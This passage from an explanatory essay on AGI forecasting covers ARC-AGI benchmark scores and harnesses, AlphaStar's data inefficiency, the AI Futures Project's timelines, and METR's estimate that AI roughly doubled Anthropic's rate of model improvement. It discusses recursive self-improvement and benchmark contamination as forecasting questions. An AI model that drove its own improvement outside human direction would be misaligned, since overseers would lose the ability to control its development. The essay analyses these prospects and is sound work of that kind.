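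The first prediction is too vague to count for or against anyone. Ruthenis attached an unusual warning to the second, writing that if models did solve mathematics, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Models have gone well past what Ruthenis expected, but they have not solved mathematics, since they have not taken over everything that mathematicians do.

Ruthenis had already changed this part of the view before the results arrived. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, from later in 2025, argues that models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI. A person can hold only about seven ideas in mind and learn a limited number of theorems in a lifetime, so they often have to invent something to make progress. A model can instead recall an obscure theorem that fits. Ruthenis thought such recall might be enough to prove or disprove many exact statements, but would not produce a new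 theory on the scale of probability theory or quantum mechanics.

The revision came first, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. Its drawback is that a great success in mathematics, which in March would have counted against the sceptical view, was later in the year compatible with even the most sceptical of Ruthenis's scenarios. Ruthenis put about 80% on scenarios in which language models can't automate their own improvement, or do so and reach a disappointing limit, 10% on models becoming generally intelligent with further development, and 5% on their being so already.

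### Sixty thousand years of StarCraft

The data-efficiency argument compares how much practice machines and people need. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", uses the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. As a generous estimate of human practice, the essay imagines a player who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of practice, so the person would have learned more than 2,500 times faster.

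Speed of learning also affects how well a skill holds up against opponents who adapt. According to some top players, AlphaStar stopped climbing because the league was small enough that they met it repeatedly and learned to beat it. AlphaStar could not adapt in return. The essay argues that the machine has the advantage in a five-game match but would lose it to the human over a hundred games in a month.

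A common reply is that developers can supply 2,500 times as much practice. They did so for StarCraft, where a computer can run many games at once. But according to the essay, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, and few of confidential business negotiations. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the essay cites, calculated that increasing the reinforcement learning of language models by as large a factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

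These obstacles are serious for a system that must learn each job from scratch, as AlphaStar learned StarCraft, but less so for one that can apply what it already knows to a new job. A human player also brings years of seeing, moving and playing other games, which the figure of 23 years leaves out. AlphaStar provides no evidence on how much new experience a broadly trained model needs to handle something unfamiliar, which is what matters for AGI.

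The essay also claimed that no language model had produced one correct and novel idea in any field, despite training on trillions of tokens. It put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, and a later note put the chance by the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000. Language models produced correct and novel mathematics in 2026, so such confidence is hard to defend, even if the points about scarce data still hold.

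### Puzzles that need no knowledge

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to find the rule and use it on a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help, and the few examples are too little data for ordinary statistical learning.

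The made-up puzzle below works this way. Each number stands for a colour, with 5 for grey, and the dots are empty cells.

```
Example 1                      Example 2                      Test
before         after           before         after           before
2 . . . . .    2 . . . . .     3 . . . . .    3 . . . . .     8 . . . . .
. 5 5 . . .    . 2 2 . . .     . 5 . . . .    . 5 . . . .     . . . . 5 5
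. 5 . . . .    . 2 . . . .     . 5 5 . . .    . 5 5 . . .     . . . . 5 .
. . . . . .    . . . . . .     . . . . 5 5    . . . . 3 3     . . . . . .
. . . . 5 5    . . . . 5 5     . . . . 5 5    . . . . 3 3     5 5 5 5 . .
```

In the first example, one grey shape takes the colour of the cell in the corner. The rule could be to recolour the upper shape, the left-hand one, the L-shaped one, the one nearest the corner or the larger one. Only recolouring the larger shape also fits the second example, where a square at the lower right changes colour and an L near the corner stays grey. So in the test, the bar of four cells along the bottom turns to colour 8 and the L stays grey.

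Solving this requires no facts about the world, but it does require what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that touching cells form an object and that objects have sizes. Chollet tried to limit the test to such assumptions, which nearly all people share, so that education would give neither people nor machines an advantage.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its tasks combine several steps or make one rule depend on another. In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the puzzle above, the recoloured shape might also slide towards the corner, but only if the grid contains a certain marker. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

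### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have discovered so far. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

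A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. The score depends on how many moves this takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that writes programs to capture a game's rules, sets out the formula. If the human benchmark for a level is *h* moves and the model finishes in *a* moves, the level scores

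min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A model that takes 100 moves to finish a level where people need 10 scores 1% for that level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The benchmark for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each one. A typical person might well fail several, so a model with a perfect score would have done better than many of the testers.

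The score counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can spend a very long time on each move without lowering its score. One full evaluation of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Computation does matter for Chollet's broader idea of efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the whole series, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

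### From 3% to 95.8%, and from 0.5% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly until models began to reason at length before answering, and then rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the benchmark. The November 2026 results are from ARC Prize, as reported by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), except for Claude's, which Mowshowitz gives in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

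| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winning competition entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
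| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The best standard score in *Tycho*, 81.2%, is slightly higher again.

Under this formula, a model would score 0.5% if it completed only the first level of every five-level game and took nearly four times as many moves as people did. It would score 79% if it completed every level and took about 12% more moves than people. But it could also score about 79% by playing most games perfectly and getting stuck in the rest, which would be a worse sign for anyone who needed it to handle whatever tasks came up.

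The low starting scores are partly a result of the tasks' design, as with Humanity's Last Exam. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the whole series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score near zero at launch therefore doesn't show how much of general intelligence the tasks cover, and it is a poor predictor of how long models will remain weak at them.

The two setups differ in the harness, the software that passes each board to the model and turns the reply into a move. The standard setup gives every model the same short prompt, which says that the model is playing a game and has to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize supplies no tools or advice. The other setup was adapted for OpenAI's models, and its harness raised the same model's score by 30 points. In general, a harness can change how a model sees the board, what notes it keeps and which tools it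 can use.

Whether those points should count depends on what kind of help the software gives. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses from three public games, then tested the harnesses on unseen games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% either way. Where the harness worked, its designers had supplied part of the solution, as an engineer does when writing a chess program. The foundation therefore keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

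Better note-keeping, by contrast, could help on any long task. The foundation expects the most general harness ideas to be built into the models eventually, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3. If the adaptation only suited OpenAI's models and contained no hints about these games, the 100% fairly measures what the model can do when properly equipped. Users rarely give a model only the bare prompt used in the standard setup.

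Many other published results come from the 25 public games. *Schema* and *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness built around visual reasoning, both use them. The foundation does not accept public-set scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, because those games are easier and developers can study them. It has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Did the models fail because they saw badly?

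Khoja and Hiscott blamed poor vision for some earlier failures on reasoning tests. If poor vision also explains the low ARC scores, those scores were never good evidence that models lack the ability to learn. But the foundation argues that models can read the boards well enough, because Claude Opus 4.6, given the right strategy, scored 97.1% on a game it had failed completely. This is convincing for that game, but it can't rule out poor vision in the game where the harness made no difference.

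*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games so that the player sees short strings of text instead of a board. People needed fewer steps than models in the original set, but not in the text versions. This suggests that models did worse in the original set partly because they had trouble with pictures. It could equally mean that the text versions took away people's advantage of eyesight, which is far better suited to boards than to strings. The text versions were also not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial.

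Weak vision probably explains some of the early gap, but not all of it. This matters less than it did in March 2026, since models have now closed most of the gap. It still matters for forecasts because, if weak vision held scores down, the rise to 79% overstates how much better models became at learning in those eight months.

### Did practice on similar puzzles supply the skill?

This objection casts more doubt on the high scores. A developer can have a model invent thousands of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. Chollet warned that extensive training can produce skill without general intelligence, and this would be an example, although the model would be practicing reasoning instead of storing answers.

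The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. It cites reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained a grid of numbers and did not mention ARC or say which colours the numbers stood for, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. This doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score, but it makes the 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 weak evidence of efficient learning.

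Another way to test understanding is to ask for more than the answer. A person who understood the colouring puzzle above could also make up a new example or say which of two grids breaks the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1, which models have nearly saturated, to test whether they can reuse an inferred rule in closely related tasks like these.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against memorisation. Of its 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different. It also tried to keep any two games from sharing a solution. Two games were probably too alike if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. A model that has only memorised the public games should therefore gain little on the private ones.

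Developers could still train models on thousands of invented games in the same general style. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared for the test, but it can reach commercial models only through the companies' interfaces and can't inspect what they were trained on. Scores rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months on a well-known test with a simple format. Such training might produce a rise like this, but so might real progress in exploring and planning, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

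Even if the model's skill came from practice on invented games, the private games were still new, and the model had to find their rules and goals in about as many moves as a person. A table of stored answers could not do that. Practice seems to have given the model a way of learning games of this kind, which is broader than skill at any single game but narrower than the ability to learn anything.

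### Who has changed their mind

In 2019 Chollet compared neural networks to lookup tables that cope only with situations close to their training. By April 2026 his side had softened this view. *ARC-AGI-3* credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and holds that modern models "excel at reasoning", but only when the model already knows the field well and answers can be checked exactly. The foundation says people are not limited in this way. That contrast is too strong, since a chemist's reasoning about reactions also depends on knowing chemistry, but people do seem to manage with much less knowledge.

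If reasoning works wherever knowledge is deep and answers are checkable, as this newer position holds, then near-saturated knowledge would supply only half of what automation requires. Mathematics has a large literature and exact checks, so automation should come early there, and it has. Psychotherapy and business negotiation lack both, so automation should take longer in those fields.

Patel's view has changed the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls asking Dario Amodei why models could not connect ideas across fields, and says that in mathematics they now do so constantly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

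Yet Patel still claims that models lack basic learning abilities. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't replace a video editor. Patel also said that a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. The ARC-AGI-3 scores seem to contradict this, but those games are silent and turn-based, and last about twenty minutes. Commercial games are much longer and often require quick reactions.

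AI researcher Ege Erdil thinks AI will become able to beat any game on the online store Steam during 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, with about a 20% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029.

Patel no longer concludes that AGI is far off because models lack an important ability. A model that learns poorly in most settings might still be excellent at AI research, which has many measurable targets, and the systems it helped to build might learn well. If so, a list of what today's models can't do is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because a model could help build systems with abilities it lacks.

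## The view that the pace of AI research matters more than what models know

Patel's change of mind rests on the idea that if AI speeds up AI research, every missing ability will arrive sooner. Forecasting AGI on this view requires estimating how much AI already speeds up research and how quickly that speedup is growing. The number of facts a model has stored matters only as far as it makes the model a better researcher, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

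The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked this view out in detail. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its early forecasting method estimated when AI would master a benchmark and then added time for a list of gaps, but the group has since replaced that method.

### Coder, researcher, expert

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer simulation of AI progress. Its main milestones are these:

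- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** one system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

The group defines AGI as the last of these. This is far more demanding than Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult, because the system has to match both the best chemist and the best lawyer.

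The researcher differs from the coder in "research taste", or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste helps it waste less time on unhelpful ones.

Once AI does all the research, the simulation follows a feedback loop. Better AI finds improvements faster, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before. All the doublings together would fit into 36 months, unless some limit intervened. If each took a third longer than the last, progress would slow down instead. In some of the group's runs, superintelligence follows within months, and in others the loop stalls until more computing power arrives.

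### How task lengths gave a date for automated coding

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours on software tasks and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. A model's 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

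The December 2025 model used these horizons to estimate how much computing power automated coding requires:

1. Estimate how fast horizons have been doubling.
2. Guess what horizon an Automated Coder needs.
3. Work out how much more effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so three times the computation and twice the efficiency make a sixfold increase.
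4. Simulate the growth of effective compute and read off when it reaches the required amount.

METR had extrapolated time horizons using only the calendar date. But that trend would slow if the supply of chips tightened and speed up if AI accelerated research, and the extra steps let the simulation include both effects.

The guess in step 2 matters a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, first thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Under the old assumptions, the horizon needs about 12.6 more doublings, which take five years and nine months. Under the new ones, it needs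 11, which take three years and eight months. About six months of that difference comes from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo set by judgement rather than measurement.

### Why the forecasters came to distrust horizons

By August the group had decided that the method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. An engineer who has spent three years on a code base knows things about it that no series of shorter tasks would test.

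They also pointed to strong disagreement over how much easier the doublings will get. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, which would never happen with steady doubling. The doublings should therefore get easier at some point. In the example above, if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings would take 27 months instead of 44.

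The measurements had also become less reliable. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide because METR's test was nearly saturated and contained few very long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models. Some of that acceleration may come from models passing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

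### Extrapolating uplift minus one

Lifland and colleagues came to prefer a method that starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. An engineer who finishes in one day what used to take two has an uplift of 2. Without AI the uplift is 1, so AI's contribution is uplift minus one. The method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals.

If uplift is *u* today, the doubling time is *d* months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

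*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The quantity to extrapolate therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

| Date | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17 |
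| May 2028 | 19 | 20 |

The projected date doesn't depend much on the uplift required. With a required uplift of 32, the median value in the full simulation, the date moves only to September 2028. It depends more on the present uplift, which is hard to estimate. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date to May 2029.

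The doubling time also relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo expects that staff exaggerate, but the doubling time is unaffected if they always exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor. This argument fails if staff exaggerated more as the models improved. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

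Forecasts for the Automated Coder had already been moving closer before the autumn. These are the dates by which each forecaster thought it as likely as not to have arrived:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

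All the August dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The three forecasters use the same simulation but still disagree by more than two years. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) upset these forecasts. Anthropic had invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,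 that METR takes no payment for such work. AI companies do, however, give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

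Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this last, lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

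In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise progress at the old rate. But Mowshowitz thinks the internal models released to staff since then rule out that reading.

Acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures as early as April, and attributed it to reasoning models, an invention that can be explained without automated researchers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration at Anthropic, but that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR confidently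 ruled out faster growth in training computation.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team that gave the 80% figure saw far more evidence than its readers can, but was itself unsure of the figure.

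### From 2 to 1.7, and from there to 10

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply gives about this number, with AI contributing 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributing 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall factor is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3.

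Even a speed-up of 1.7 was a surprise, because in August Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of one that large by November at less than 4%. The group had also judged that real-world progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but the new estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of that scenario.

Speeding up overall progress also requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what doubling the pace would require. Models improve through better software and more training computation, and faster researchers affect only the software. To double the overall pace, software has to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds.

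Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour. Every researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day, which hiring more people would not achieve. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate, but Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain, and self-reports are a poor check on it.

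Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt the attribution to AI. METR had ruled out computation for training as the cause, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers computation for experiments a likely one. Under Cotra's assumption of equal importance, a company with four times the usual computation for experiments would improve its software twice as fast without any help from AI. If AI's share were smaller, the forecast would be considerably weaker, because only AI's contribution drives the feedback loop.

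### Six routes to a Superhuman AI Researcher

Lifland and colleagues used five simple models and a modified version of their simulation to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | What it uses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | A straight-line continuation of recent progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
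| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point of capability adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop driven by software alone | During 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | Only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them share evidence. Several rely on METR's estimate of how much AI has contributed, and others use what Anthropic or its staff reported about themselves. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates move later.

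The earliest date is also the least secure. The forecasters ran the simulation many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. But that outcome was very unlikely in Kokotajlo's version of the model. When something happens that a model treated as very unlikely, the model may be wrong in some basic way, and keeping only the runs that match doesn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times, the date moved later.

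However, some of the simple methods are deliberately conservative. The research taste and automation-level methods assume that automation will not speed up progress further, and both still give dates in 2027.

All the update's authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. The authors put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

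### Twelve minutes or twenty-seven hours

On 21 November the technology writer Ramez Naam objected that forecasts of this kind describe performance on benchmarks rather than on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on real internal work. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

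Naam also made the comparison for the most advanced AI as of 1 September. Its inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

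OpenAI's data come from its report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, dated 18 November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

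The 46% success rate helps explain how the internal horizon can be so short. If agents succeed at almost half of the tasks that last two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, and their 80% horizon is about a tenth of that or less. OpenAI's agents can often do an afternoon's work, but a manager who needs an 80% success rate can rely on them only for short tasks.

Naam lists three objections that critics have raised:

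- The index may be the wrong measure. Nobody observed a 26.7-hour horizon, and converting index scores into task lengths adds error. But even the wide interval for Opus 4.6 runs only from under half the central estimate to between five and six times it, so ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.
- Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little Anthropic data to use, because the company has not published comparable figures, so this remains possible. It would take an enormous lead to close the gap.
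- Some internal tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as posed, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could be very short even if it was good at everything feasible.

The third objection is the most promising, because a modest share of impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. It explains the slow growth since June less well, unless that share was rising.

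METR's own work partly supports Naam. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. A time horizon based mainly on tasks with checkable answers will therefore overstate what models can do in a typical research job.

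Naam's comparison most weakens the method that the AI Futures Project already distrusted. The November forecast relies mainly on the measured pace of progress, and AI can raise that pace without working alone for long. Suppose a researcher gives AI 200 small jobs a day, each of which would take a person 12 minutes. That is 40 hours of human work, so the researcher may get several times as much done if checking the results is quick. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without anyone assigning or checking its jobs, so slow growth in reliability is direct evidence against reaching that milestone early.

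### What the forecasts assume about judgement and data

The AI Futures Project now uses a measured pace instead of the list of gaps, but it still has to assume that one ability in particular will keep improving. In its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a more independent automated researcher by March 2028, later than most of the dates in the table above.

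Suppose this kind of judgement takes up a tenth of a researcher's time and AI can't do it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research labour would go at most ten times as fast. An uplift of 10 today would then be close to a ceiling, while the forecasters treat it as a point on a rising curve. They have some reason to, since AI has been taking over a growing share of the work and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But METR also found that none of the evaluations models had designed was useful to its staff, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

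Memory and learning could be limits too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about what current methods can't do, but he found the claims about continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible. GPT-5 scored zero for the first on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and the second is the core of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Automated researchers may supply these abilities later if AI research can proceed without them. Otherwise, these gaps will delay the Superhuman AI Researcher itself.

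The last step, from superhuman AI research to expert performance at nearly everything, has the least evidence. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will be enough, because other fields need data that a company can't produce on its own computers. Faster AI research doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner, for example. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it can't settle this dispute.

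The forecast also depends on the stock of human knowledge as a source of data. The simulation assumes that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms, and its median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. In December 2025, Lifland moved that date to mid-2032, partly because data might run short and text written by models might be a poor substitute.

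## How much existing knowledge models have absorbed

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. But in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the model correctly answered 39% of 6,000 difficult questions from professional and academic fields. Both results can be right because the tests used different kinds of facts and defined success differently.

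Whether models lack facts or just fail to recall them matters for the claim that knowledge is nearly saturated. If models have stored almost everything but can't always recall it, better training methods could make them more knowledgeable without new text. If they never stored the rarer facts, they need larger networks or more text about those facts.

### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, distinguish two reasons for a model's wrong answer. The model may never have encoded the fact (the "empty shelves" of the paper's title), meaning that it can't reproduce the fact even when given the kind of text it would have learned it from. Or it may have encoded the fact but fail to recall it (the "lost keys") when a question is worded or ordered differently.

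One of the 2,150 facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each model gets ten tasks about it:

- Two tasks test encoding. One gives the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, and the model has to continue it. The other gives the same lead-in but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because chat models often continue a passage in some plausible way that never names anyone.
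- Four tasks test knowledge, without the passage. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, once in Wikipedia's words and once in casual English. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.
- Four multiple-choice tasks repeat the knowledge questions with four options each.

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each model answered every question eight times directly and eight times after "thinking", or writing out its reasoning, about 4.5 million answers in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13, marked the answers, and each question got the grade

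*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Vague answers and refusals don't count either way. A model passes a question if *g* is above 0.5. If it names Paterson five times, gives a wrong name twice and once replies that it doesn't know, its grade is 5/7, or 0.71, and it passes.

A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. It knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions.

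### Five profiles

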